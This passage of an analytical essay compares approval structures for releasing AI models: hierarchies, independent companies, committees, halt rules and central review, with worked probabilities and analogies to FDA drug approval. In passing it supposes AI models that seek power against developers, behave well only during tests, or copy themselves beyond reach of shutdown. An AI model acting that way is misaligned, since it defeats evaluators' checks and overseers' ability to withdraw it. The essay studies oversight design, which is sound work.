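However, more variable leadership doesn't by itself mean more unsafe approvals on average. Suppose that two layers of reviewers approve an unsafe model 1% of the time under a good leader and 7% of the time under a bad one, and that half of all leaders are good. The average is 4%, as in the worked example. If a single project reviews five unsafe candidates under the same leader, the chance that it approves at least one is 4.9% under a good leader and 30.4% under a bad one, or 17.7% on average. If five companies with separately chosen leaders each review one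 unsafe candidate, the chance that at least one is approved is 18.5%. The single project is slightly less likely on average to approve an unsafe model, but its risk depends far more on one appointment.

The stronger reason to worry about a bad leader is that bad leadership may be hard to detect. Sah and Stiglitz note that when several organizations do similar work, each can be rewarded according to how it performs relative to the others. A regulator who sees four careful AI companies and one careless one knows that the careless one could do better. With only one project, the regulator would have no such comparison, and the project's leaders could more easily present their failures as unavoidable.

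Forethought thinks that whether there is one project or several matters much less than whether it is a good or bad version of that arrangement. If so, the number of projects matters partly because it affects how likely the bad versions are and how easily people can correct them.

### One good apple

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note with Rose Hadshar, answered the urn argument by pointing to what one responsible project could do for the others. He thought that although one bad apple may spoil the bunch, it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch".

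One responsible company might discover an alignment method that works for much more capable systems and share it with the others. It might show by experiment that standard training methods produce AIs that seek power against their developers' wishes. It might also develop safety practices that a business can afford, so other companies could no longer claim they were impossible. Each of these would help the whole field, even if the other companies had contributed nothing.

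Aaron Scher, the reader who proposed the urn argument, agreed that some of these achievements would matter. He gave a shared alignment method a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe if achieved, the experimental evidence 30% and the safety practices 20%. His main doubt was whether companies would share their work, since publishing a working alignment method would give valuable trade secrets to competitors. He had seen companies publish little safety research that was directly useful in products. Most of what they published was further from application, such as work on understanding what happens inside AI models.

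Davidson accepted that companies might keep a method secret, though he thought sharing it would fit many companies' stated missions. A company that kept its method secret could still use its aligned AI to investigate whether rivals' systems were aligned. It could also try to win customers by proving that its own system was safe. Scher expected fewer than 500 people to be able to check such a proof. Davidson replied that everyone else could rely on a regulator or a government safety institute, as people often do with technical questions.

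Several companies may do better than a merged project even if they keep most of their discoveries to themselves. Suppose five companies each have a 40% chance of finding a working method, and a merged project has the same chance as any one of them. The chance that at least one of the five finds a method is 92%. If each successful company shares its method only a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one shares is 41%, almost the same as the merged project's 40%. On these figures, the separate companies do better if they would share more than about one discovery in four.

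The comparison favors the companies in two ways. They might all try the same approach, and then their chances of success would not be independent. A merged project would also have more researchers than any one company, with no trade secrets between them. If it ran five independent research teams, it could have a 92% chance too. To do that, its leaders would have to keep funding approaches they didn't believe in, which the fusion researchers' critic thinks governments failed to do.

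A safety method also has to reach the companies that would otherwise build something dangerous, and they have to use it. Scher has argued elsewhere that superintelligent AIs could produce a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies, and that aligned AIs would fail to defend the world against at least one of them. If so, a single company that ignored the shared method could still cause a catastrophe.

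Evidence of danger would be easier to share than a method, because a company could publish it without revealing how to build anything. Davidson thought that strong evidence would change the behavior of executives, technical staff, regulators and open-source developers, but that it would be less likely to appear if only one of the five leading companies, picked at random, remained. Scher said that either the government would then stop other companies from building more capable systems, which he regarded as a form of centralization, or the companies would hold back voluntarily, perhaps for one to three years, until others caught up. The exchange made him more optimistic about the value of such evidence, although he still expected it to be unclear and people to disagree about what it meant.

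An organization makes an omission error when it rejects a safe model, and also when it abandons a safety idea that would have worked. A strict hierarchy could therefore make AI more dangerous by rejecting unfamiliar safety research. Approving a bad research idea usually does less harm than releasing an unsafe model, because a failed experiment mostly wastes time and money. The harm is greater if developers wrongly conclude that the method works and rely on it. The case for several independent decision-makers is therefore stronger for choosing safety research than for choosing which models to release.

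Davidson was also the co-author who thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. Racing was part of his reason, but the worked example gives a similar result without it. With equal stakes, a single reviewer scores 68, two independent firms score 72 and six score 65.2. The second firm adds more safe models than unsafe ones, but a third would add only 0.7 safe models and 2.6 unsafe ones, because almost all the safe models have gone ahead by then. With the stricter reviewers, who reject more safe models, the best number is four, although three is almost as good.

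## The case that approval rules matter more than the number of projects

The number of projects doesn't determine who has to approve a decision. The comparisons so far mostly assume that every layer of a merged project has to agree, while each company can go ahead without the others. But a merged project could let any of its teams start a training run, and a government could require several companies to get the same regulator's consent before starting one.

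If any one of five divisions in a merged project could approve a model alone, the project would make 13.4 commission errors in the worked example, the same as five independent companies. The formulas depend on how many reviewers there are and how many must agree, not on whether they share an employer.

Forethought argues more broadly that good and bad versions of each arrangement differ more than the arrangements themselves do. A single project could be a monopoly that gives a small group unchecked power, or an accountable body with thorough checks on it. Several companies could face rules that waste their time without preventing disasters, or rules that reliably prevent them. Forethought finds it easy to choose between the versions of each arrangement, but hard to say which arrangement is better overall. Its judgment also covers racing, security and the concentration of power, and doesn't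 rest on a calculation, although the calculation for mistaken approvals alone is fairly simple.

### Committees

In the committees that Sah and Stiglitz studied, all n members judge every project. If each member approves with probability p, the chance of exactly j approvals is C(n, j) × pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. With a consensus level of k, the committee's chance of approval is the sum of these chances for every j from k to n.

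Suppose a committee of three reviewers from the worked example passes a model when at least two approve. A safe model gets three approvals with probability 0.729 and exactly two with probability 0.243, so the committee passes 97.2% of safe models. For an unsafe model, the probabilities are 0.008 and 0.096, so the committee passes 10.4% of unsafe models. A single reviewer passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. The committee therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds, which no pure hierarchy or polyarchy can do.

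Larger committees do better still. A five-member committee that requires four approvals passes 91.9% of safe models and 0.7% of unsafe ones. It approves more safe models than a two-layer hierarchy and fewer unsafe ones than a three-layer hierarchy.

The best consensus level depends on how harmful each of the two errors is. Raising it from two to three in the committee of three changes the decision only for models with exactly two approvals. In the example, these are 19.4 safe models and 1.9 unsafe ones, so unanimity is better only if the harm from approving an unsafe model is more than about ten times the benefit from approving a safe one. In the committee of five, raising the level from four to five rejects 26.2 more safe models and 0.13 more unsafe ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 200 times the benefit.

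Sah and Stiglitz also found that the best consensus level rises when the pool of projects gets worse and when the committee grows. Each new member raises it by less than one approval. If reviewers are equally likely to make either error, it rises by about one approval for every two new members.

However, majority voting helps only if each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the previous section's example, each reviewer would approve an unusual but safe design with probability 0.3. At least two of three reviewers would approve it only 21.6% of the time, so the committee would do worse than one reviewer and would need a lower consensus level. Sah and Stiglitz note that a very large committee makes almost no errors if the required share of approvals lies between p2 and p1, so whether a rule is good depends on the reviewers who use it.

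Li and Hai tested how much the choice of consensus level matters. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on such things as factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. They then compared simple majorities with consensus levels chosen using the models' error rates and the loss from each kind of error. On cases held back for testing, the chosen levels cut the average loss by about 13% with the same reviewers. Allowing for the models' shared mistakes cut it by only a few percent more. But Li and Hai could measure error rates in advance because every case had a known answer, while an organization deciding whether to release a new AI model would have to guess them.

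### What reviews cost

A three-layer hierarchy and a three-member committee that requires unanimity approve the same models, but the committee needs more reviews because every member examines every model. The expected number of reviews per project in a hierarchy is (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). For the 100 candidates in the example, this comes to 242 reviews, compared with 300 for the committee.

On the other hand, a committee is faster, because its members can review a model at the same time, whereas a model that passes a three-layer hierarchy goes through three reviews in turn. Sah and Stiglitz point out that such delays are harmful when competitors may finish first, as in a patent race. A company in a hurry would therefore have a reason to prefer a committee even if it cost more.

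A committee that requires two approvals out of three can also save reviews by calling in the third member only when the first two disagree. In the example this happens with 20.8 of the 100 candidates, so the committee reaches the same decisions with 221 reviews. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applies this procedure to a person and an AI system, with a second person to break ties. In data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and reduced the cost by 28–44%.

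The organization can also easily adjust its strictness by changing the AI system's pass rate. If each person approves with probability p and the AI with probability m, the procedure approves a project with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)m. An AI that always refuses (m = 0) turns the two people into a hierarchy, and one that always approves (m = 1) turns them into a polyarchy. With an AI that passed 70% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, the same people would approve 74.9 safe models and 1.1 unsafe ones, a stricter result than the ordinary committee's 77.8 and 2.1.

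### Chains in parallel

Running several hierarchies side by side can also reduce both errors. Sah and Stiglitz call this a polyarchy of hierarchies, and the earlier calculations for multi-layer companies used the same structure. Two chains of two reviewers pass 96.4% of safe models and 7.8% of unsafe ones, which is again better than a single reviewer on both measures. The first chain rejects nearly all the unsafe models but also many safe ones, and the second chain approves most of the safe models that the first rejected.

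| Arrangement | Safe models approved (of 80) | Unsafe models approved (of 20) | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 72 | 4 | 100 |
| Polyarchy of 3 | 79.9 | 9.8 | 138 |
| Hierarchy of 3 | 58.3 | 0.16 | 242 |
| Committee, 3 of 3 | 58.3 | 0.16 | 300 |
| Committee, 2 of 3 | 77.8 | 2.1 | 300 |
| Committee, 2 of 3, third member only breaks ties | 77.8 | 2.1 | 221 |
| Two chains of 2 | 77.1 | 1.6 | 228 |
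| Committee, 4 of 5 | 73.5 | 0.13 | 500 |

The two chains could belong to two companies or to two divisions of a merged project. Either way, they approve every model that at least three of the four reviewers would approve, and any model that only two would approve if those two are in the same chain.

In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) generalize these results to every structure between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy. They prove which arrangement of a given number of fallible people makes an organization most reliable, and show how reliability changes as people join. They also apply the method to a bank. In an earlier working paper, *The Human version of Moore-Shannon's Theorem*, Kristensen and Knudsen (2007) ask how many fallible people it takes to reach a given level of reliability. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree*, they found that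 mixed structures can achieve combinations of errors that pure ones can't, but have to consult more people.

A good structure gets better when a copy of the whole organization replaces each member, an arrangement Ioannides (2011) considers in *Complexity and Organizational Architecture*. If each of the four reviewers in the two chains became a pair of chains, the resulting sixteen reviewers would pass 99.5% of safe models and 1.2% of unsafe ones. A committee of nine that required six approvals would achieve comparable accuracy without nesting, passing 99.2% of safe models and 0.3% of unsafe ones.

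Sah and Stiglitz wondered why real organizations are often simple when a more complex design could usually do better. They suggest that simple designs may cope better with change, since a complex design that suits one pool of projects may suit the next badly. This is a reason to be cautious about finely tuned approval rules in AI, where both the models and their tests change within months.

### When anyone may stop

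If any member of a group may stop a project, the project needs unanimous consent to go ahead. If each of n members independently consents with probability p, the chance of going ahead is pⁿ. This rule can be very strict in a large group. If 100 employees each had a 1% chance of wrongly halting a safe training run, only 37% of safe runs would finish without a halt.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends such a rule for a US government AGI project, but makes the halts short. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated contact, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. The employee might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, it would be escalated to the project's board and a senior government official within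 several more hours, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. A mistaken halt would therefore usually delay training by some hours, whereas the project would lose the model if a permanent veto were mistaken.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power. Employees could instead submit requests for a pause, which the compliance or risk monitoring team would review quickly. But if an AI system could become uncontrollable within minutes, even a quick review might take too long.

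Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. This requirement has the opposite effect to the first one. If several people in turn must agree to extend a pause, any one of them can end it by refusing, so a hierarchy for extending pauses works as a polyarchy for resuming training. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what happens when the reviewers can't agree. Suppose the board has five members. If four votes are needed to resume training, the board resumes 91.9% of safe runs and 0.7% of unsafe ones. If four votes are needed to extend the pause, two members who want to resume are enough to end it, and the board resumes almost all safe runs but also 26.3% of unsafe ones. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority to resume training after a pause, so the default at that stage would be to stay stopped.

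The board would also have to approve each model by a supermajority at several checkpoints, for example before pre-training, before post-training (which refines the model's behavior), before the project uses it internally and before it gets new permissions. Before each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. If the same board of five made fresh, independent judgments each time, only 71% of safe models would pass four checkpoints. In practice, members would probably repeat most of their earlier votes. The figure would then be closer to the 91.9% for a single checkpoint, but the later votes would also catch fewer unsafe models.

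For reversible decisions, such as changing the reporting rules, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's result that the consensus level should rise with the harm a mistaken approval would do. The board would also concentrate on the largest models, while the project might run many smaller training runs at once. The project could therefore be strict about its most powerful models and quite permissive about small experiments.

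A board at the top of a chain also normally receives too little information. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017) cites Christensen and Knudsen's point that hierarchies filter out most information on its way up. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to prevent this by having technical teams report dangerous capabilities directly to the board and by giving employees a protected channel for dissent.

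Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a similar mix of rules. The US would hold 52% of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries. But the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. If each could use them alone, any country could block a project the others had approved. At the pass rate of 0.9, all nine would let a safe project continue only 39% of the time. Forethought doubts that the US would accept the kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips.

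### One approval for several companies

Forethought's note on merging Western projects describes two arrangements that lie between a full merger and independent companies. In the first, a central body does only pre-training and safety testing, and it must share models close to the best available. Several companies receive these models, adapt them and sell access. In the second, the companies train their own models but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable one.

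These arrangements divide the work differently but can have the same approval structure. In both, a model needs approval from the central body and then from any one company. If the central body approves with probability c and each of five companies independently approves with probability p, a model goes ahead with probability c[1 − (1 − p)⁵].

| Arrangement | Safe models approved (of 80) | Unsafe models approved (of 20) |
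|---|---|---|
| One project, two layers | 64.8 | 0.8 |
| One project, any of five divisions may approve | 80.0 | 13.4 |
| Five companies, no central approval | 80.0 | 13.4 |
| Five companies and one central reviewer | 72.0 | 2.7 |
| Five companies and a central committee, 2 of 3 | 77.8 | 1.4 |
| Five companies and a central committee, 3 of 4 | 75.8 | 0.4 |

Five companies under the committee of four reject fewer safe models and approve fewer unsafe ones than the two-layer merged project. But the merged project could adopt the same committee, and would then approve 75.8 safe models and 0.5 unsafe ones. The number of projects hardly matters once that committee is in place.

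This assumes that when the central body refuses a model, the refusal applies to every company. If a single central reviewer judged each company's version separately, an unsafe model would have five chances to pass, and unsafe approvals would rise from 2.7 to 3.7.

The body that does the pre-training can stop companies from adapting a model by not training it or not sharing it. But it can judge only the dangers that exist when it hands the model over. If a company's own changes made a safe model dangerous, nobody else would have to approve the result. With five companies and the usual pass rate, there is a 67% chance that at least one would approve a given unsafe change. This arrangement therefore reduces commission errors more if the danger comes mainly from pre-training than if it comes mainly from what companies do afterwards. Forethought's own reason for suggesting it is to limit the central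 project's power.

One objection is that the rules depend partly on the number of projects. Sah and Stiglitz argued in their 1985 paper that a hierarchy that decentralizes itself is equivalent to a polyarchy only if its leaders firmly commit not to intervene. Otherwise, leaders who have the right to intervene also have a duty to do so when circumstances call for it, and must gather the information they need. A merged AGI project that tried to copy the rules of separate companies, for example by letting its divisions decide independently, would therefore need such a commitment. Its director would find that hard to keep if one division were about to release a model that the director thought unsafe.

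Strict rules may be no easier to keep in a single project. Forethought argues that a single project could abandon its internal checks more easily because they would be a matter of policy, whereas competition forces separate companies to check each other. It also asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful. If so, the number of projects still matters because it affects how long a good rule lasts. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give the board its authority by law, which would at least prevent the project's leaders from removing that authority on their own.

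## How much worse is approving an unsafe model than rejecting a safe one?

The two-member polyarchy in the worked example does better than the two-layer hierarchy when the stakes are equal. People who expect an unsafe AGI to cause a catastrophe would say the stakes are far from equal. The harm-to-benefit ratio measures how unequal they are. It is the harm from approving an average unsafe model divided by the benefit from approving an average safe one.

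### Break-even ratios

The hierarchy approves 14.4 fewer safe models than the polyarchy and 6.4 fewer unsafe ones, so it is better when the harm from approving an unsafe model is more than 2.25 times (14.4/6.4) the benefit of approving a safe one.

That threshold is low, but it depends on how many candidates are unsafe and how strict the reviewers are. If half the candidates were unsafe, the break-even ratio would be 0.56. With the original mix of candidates and the stricter reviewers, who pass 70% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, it would be 9.3.

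At higher ratios, an arrangement can do more harm than approving nothing. This happens above a ratio of about 6 for five independent firms, 11 for two firms and 81 for the two-layer hierarchy. Someone who thinks an unsafe model is 1,000 times as bad as a safe one is good should therefore prefer approving nothing to any of these arrangements.

More layers would help, but each one is harder to justify than the last. The second layer rejects 7.2 safe models and 3.2 unsafe ones, so it is worth adding if approving an unsafe model is more than 2.25 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. The third layer receives nine-tenths as many safe models as the second but only a fifth as many unsafe ones, so the ratio it needs is 4.5 times as high. The required ratio rises by the same factor with every further layer.

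| Layers | Cost ratio that justifies the last layer | Safe models approved (of 80) | Unsafe models approved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 64.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 58.3 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 45.6 | 52.5 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 205 | 47.2 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 923 | 42.5 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 4,152 | 38.3 | 0.0003 |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the best number of layers is six, and 53% of safe models pass. At a ratio of a million, it is only ten, and 35% pass. Sah and Stiglitz give a general formula for the best number of layers when reviews cost nothing. It is approximately ln(β × ln p2/ln p1)/ln(p1/p2), where β is the cost ratio multiplied by the number of unsafe candidates per safe one. The best number therefore grows only with the logarithm of the cost ratio. At a ratio of 1,000 the formula gives 5.5, and six layers are slightly better than five.

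The cost of reviewing can decide such a close comparison. If each review cost 1% of what a safe model is worth, five layers would be better than six, because the sixth would review 47 models and stop almost no unsafe ones.

High stakes are a reason for stricter review, but they don't by themselves favor a merger. If approving an unsafe model is 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a single project with six layers of review produces a net benefit equal to 41 safe approvals. Five companies with seven layers each would produce 76, because a safe model that one company wrongly rejects can still pass at another. A single project could produce 70 with a nine-member committee that required seven approvals. These figures require every reviewer's errors to be independent, which is a strong assumption for the 35 reviewers in the five companies.

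### When a few models do most of the harm

An average ratio doesn't distinguish a model that is slightly worse than no model from one that kills millions of people. Sah and Stiglitz found that a long tail of very bad projects can favor polyarchy if reviewers recognize the worst ones most reliably.

Suppose two pools of projects have the same average value, zero, and the same spread. In the first, half the projects gain 3 and half lose 3. In the second, nine in ten gain 1 and one in ten loses 9. Suppose also that a reviewer passes an average project half the time, and that the pass rate rises or falls by 5 percentage points for each unit of value. In the first pool, reviewers pass 65% of the good projects and 35% of the bad ones, and the hierarchy and the polyarchy gain the same value. In the second, they pass 55% of the good projects but only 5% of the projects that lose 9, and the polyarchy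 gains 36 more units of value per 100 projects than the hierarchy.

The tail adds 2N × s²σ³r to the polyarchy's relative profit, where N is the number of projects, s is the change in the pass rate per unit of value, σ is the standard deviation of values and r measures how far the pool leans toward large losses. The term is positive whenever r is, but it comes from assuming that the pass rate keeps falling linearly as projects get worse.

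That assumption matters a lot for AI. Suppose that 18 of the 20 unsafe models in the worked example each do as much harm as a safe model does good, and the other two each do 100 times as much. On average, an unsafe model then does about 11 times as much harm as a safe model does good. The table varies only the chance that a reviewer passes each of the two disastrous models, with the chance for the other 18 adjusted so that reviewers still pass 20% of unsafe models overall. The results are in units of the good done by approving one safe model.

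| Chance that a reviewer passes a disastrous model | Net benefit, hierarchy of 2 | Net benefit, polyarchy of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 | 68 |
| 20% | 56 | 1 |
| 50% | 14 | −76 |
| 90% | −97 | −123 |

If reviewers almost always recognize the disastrous models, the polyarchy is slightly better, even though the average ratio is far above 2.25. If they recognize them only half the time, the hierarchy is much better. In the last row, disastrous models look as safe as the safe ones, which could happen if they behaved well only during tests. Each extra layer then rejects the same proportion of safe and disastrous models, and no number of layers would make the approvals worthwhile.

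If disastrous models looked safer to reviewers than safe ones, extra layers of review would increase the share of approved models that are disastrous. So people who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about approval rules if they disagree about how often reviewers would catch the worst models.

### What a rejected safe model costs

Supporters of a merger tend to treat rejecting a safe model as a delay, while opponents point to the benefits people lose in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes an unusually strong case that these losses matter. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if one considers only the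 interests of existing people.

In the simplest of his models, launching a superintelligence increases existing people's life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%. That implies a cost ratio of about 0.03, because the gain from success is roughly 32 times the loss from failure. But the model compares launching with never launching, and a rejection doesn't have to be permanent.

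Suppose an approval board could reject a superintelligence and reconsider it a year later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if the board wrongly rejected a safe system, that share of people would lose the chance of a much longer life. If it approved a system that killed everybody, everybody would lose that chance. On the same view of whose interests count, the wrong approval would be about 130 times as bad as the wrong rejection. If only one unsafe system in a hundred was lethal and the others did little harm, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. The ratio depends more on the length of the delay and the chance that an unsafe system is lethal than on the comparison with surgery.

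Bostrom leaves out future generations, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he emphasizes that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. Counting people who might otherwise live later would raise the ratio a lot. One commenter on the paper objected that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and had almost no relevance to policy. The reply was that the calculation could be one component of a more complex moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who was 58 and doubted that he would reach 65 if the race continued, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances.

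The ratio also depends on who is choosing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Better safety techniques may not always reduce extinction risk, because such actors could respond by deploying sooner. This is a reason to keep the decision away from the people who would personally gain most from it, whether they are a company's executives or the leaders of a merged project.

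A careful developer may also lose ground to a careless one whenever it rejects a model. Suppose that every rejection, right or wrong, has a 5% chance of leading to an unsafe approval somewhere else, and that the cost ratio is 1,000. Rejecting a safe model then does 51 units of expected harm, 1 from the lost benefit and 50 from the added risk. Rejecting an unsafe one prevents 950 units instead of 1,000. The effective ratio is 950/51, or about 19, and the best number of layers falls from six to three. Making the catastrophe worse also increases the expected harm from each rejection, so it hardly changes these results, and the effective ratio can never exceed 19 at a 5% chance.

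This result supports arguments on both sides. A merger would remove the domestic rivals that might fill the gap left by a rejected model, so a merged project could be stricter than a single company could. But it would still have foreign rivals, and if rejections gave them the lead, the merged project would have less reason to add layers of approval than if only the size of the catastrophe mattered.

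Some safe models would also be useful for safety research. Suppose that using one of them lowered each reviewer's pass rate for unsafe models from 20% to 19%. A two-layer hierarchy would then approve 0.722 unsafe models per batch instead of 0.8. If approving an unsafe model is 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, this reduction is worth as much as 78 safe approvals per batch, which is about the number of safe models in the whole batch. Rejecting such a model would be a very serious error of omission. However, a developer could keep much of the benefit, at less risk, by using the model for internal research without releasing it.

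### Harm that nobody can undo

How bad an error is depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose that a safe model would do one unit of good a month for two years, and an unsafe one would do one unit of harm a month for the same period. If the developer can get a rejected safe model approved six months later, rejecting it loses 6 units of good. If someone notices the harm from the unsafe model and withdraws it after two months, approving it does 2 units of harm, a third of the loss from rejecting the safe one. But if nobody can withdraw the unsafe model, approving it does 24 units of harm, four times that loss. The better arrangement then switches from the polyarchy to the hierarchy, although the unsafe model does no more harm per month.

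A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that the public has downloaded, and it might be unable to switch off one that had copied itself elsewhere. The same model could therefore warrant a lenient approval rule for a limited trial and a strict one for public download.

An error that ended civilization would also destroy the value of every later project. Suppose an organization expects to approve 5,000 more safe models, and one unsafe approval in a hundred would end civilization. Even without counting the people who would die, the lost future approvals make the expected loss from each unsafe approval 50 times the value of a safe one, which is enough to justify a fourth layer.

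Rejecting a safe model can also do irreversible harm. People who die waiting for a treatment don't benefit when it arrives, and a developer that loses its lead may never regain it. But most rejected models can be reviewed again, so irreversibility usually makes approving an unsafe model worse relative to rejecting a safe one.

### Drug approval

Drug regulators face the same trade-off, and medicine has better data on the harm from each error. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a trial to give an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether this limit suits the severity of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, the limit that minimized expected harm was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so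 the standard was too lenient.

An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the calculation in detail. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the harm from approving an ineffective drug by the average severity of side effects from medical treatment, which was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They measured the harm from rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease under existing treatments, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For pancreatic cancer, a wrong rejection is therefore about ten times as bad as a wrong approval. For prostate cancer, it is somewhat less bad than a wrong approval.

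The best limit was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases examined. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, for example, but 1.3% for diabetes. These results assume that half of the drugs in trials work. If 60% of the drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%.

Until recently the FDA also relied on two successful trials, which amounts to a two-layer hierarchy. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior officials at the agency, calculate that the second trial cuts approvals of inert drugs from 250 in 10,000 to 6. But they announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would become the default. A trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years, and they argued that a second one gives false assurance if it has the same flaws as the first.

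If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting that a drug works, a common target, then requiring two trials lowers an effective drug's chance of approval to 64%. If half of all drugs work, the second trial is worthwhile only when approving an ineffective drug is at least 6.6 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. None of Montazerhodjat and Lo's 25 diseases has a ratio close to that. If only one drug in ten works, the break-even ratio falls to 0.73, and a second trial is justified for prostate cancer but still not for pancreatic cancer.

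In practice, the FDA had been accepting less evidence for years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017, new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study. The formal change may not last, however, because RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports a retreat from policies that Makary had announced in journals.

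Comparing drug approval with AI supports matching the strictness of review to the stakes rather than setting a single limit for every model. It gives less support to leniency, because a patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an ineffective drug bears the risk personally and has little to lose, whereas an unsafe AI model could harm people who never used it. The FDA can also withdraw a drug, and approving a bad one doesn't stop it from approving others later.

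### Estimating the ratio

Existing rules reveal something about the ratio their designers have in mind. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backward from the FDA's 2.5% limit and found that it would suit a disease with a severity of only 0.02 to 0.04, milder than nearly all of those they studied. If an AI developer's reviewers and candidates resemble those in the worked example, judging two layers better than either one or three implies a ratio between 2.25 and 10.1. If that developer also said it feared extinction, it would have to explain why it used only two layers, since that fear suggests a higher ratio.

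Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a panel of patients, doctors, companies and officials could estimate how bad each kind of error is, while the regulator alone decided whether to approve each drug. A similar panel for AI might not agree on a number, but it could find out whether its members disagreed about the harm, the benefits or the chance that a rival would release a similar model if one were rejected.

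Developers could measure some of these quantities by recording how long it takes to discover and withdraw a harmful model, and how much users lose when a safe one is delayed. They could also study whether past delays led customers to switch to less careful rivals. To test the long-tail assumption, they could build models with deliberate flaws of varying severity in a secure setting, and have reviewers assess them without knowing which flaws each model had. If reviewers caught the worst flaws most often, the case for several projects would be stronger. If severe but well-hidden flaws passed as often as mild ones, developers would have reason to improve their tests before adding more layers of approval.

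## Do reviewers relax when others also review?

The calculations so far hold pass rates fixed. If each reviewer in a two-layer hierarchy passed 45% of unsafe models instead of 20%, the hierarchy would approve 20% of them (0.45²), the same share as a single reviewer with the original standards. The second layer would then no longer reduce unsafe approvals. The pass rate per reviewer that cancels the benefit of extra layers is 58% with three layers and 72% with five.

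The effect on safe models depends on why the reviewers became more lenient. If they examine models as carefully as before but give more of them the benefit of the doubt, they also pass more safe ones. If their errors follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the two reviewers together would approve 76 of the 80 safe models, compared with 72 for one reviewer. They would make as many commission errors as the single reviewer and fewer omission errors. But if they took less care, and each still passed only 90% of safe models, together they would approve 64.8 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, which is worse than one careful reviewer working alone.

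### Choosing a cut-off

Sah and Stiglitz studied the more benign kind of leniency. In their model, each reviewer observes a project's true value plus a random error and chooses a cut-off for approving it. Reviewers can't share what they observed, and a firm can't tell a new project from one the other firm has refused.

However, reviewers know how the organization works and can allow for what the others have already filtered out. In the worked example, only 5% of the models that reach a hierarchy's upper layer are unsafe. A firm in a polyarchy receives half of the new candidates (40 safe and 10 unsafe) plus the other firm's rejects (4 safe and 8 unsafe), so about 29% of the models it sees are unsafe, and nobody will check the ones it approves. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that firms in a polyarchy should choose stricter cut-offs than bureaus in a hierarchy. They think this may be why companies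 often demand an expected return of 20% from new projects, although their actual returns average much less.

Firms could do better by labelling the projects they refuse, because each could then be strict with projects the other had refused and more lenient with new ones. An AI company would give its competitors such a label if it announced that it had shelved a type of model for safety reasons.

### When the polyarchy is stricter overall

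A polyarchy can approve fewer bad projects than a hierarchy, because its stricter cut-offs can more than offset the second chances it gives rejected projects. Sah and Stiglitz found this in an example where good and bad projects have equal stakes and every error up to some maximum size is equally likely.

When errors are uniform, moving the cut-off changes the pass rates for good and bad projects by the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant. Uniform errors also have a maximum size, so some cut-off is strict enough to stop every bad project. In the worked example, where the gap is 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2), the most lenient sensible cut-off passes every safe model and 30% of unsafe ones, and the strictest passes 70% of safe models and no unsafe ones.

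If fewer than half the projects are good, both firms in the polyarchy choose the strictest cut-off. Each firm then approves 70% of the good projects it sees and none of the bad ones, so together they approve 91% of the good projects. Sah and Stiglitz wrote in 1984 that a hierarchy never chooses the strictest cut-off, but they considered only hierarchies whose two bureaus use the same cut-off. Their 1985 revision corrects this. When good projects are scarce, the best hierarchy has one lenient bureau and one strict one, and it also approves no bad projects.

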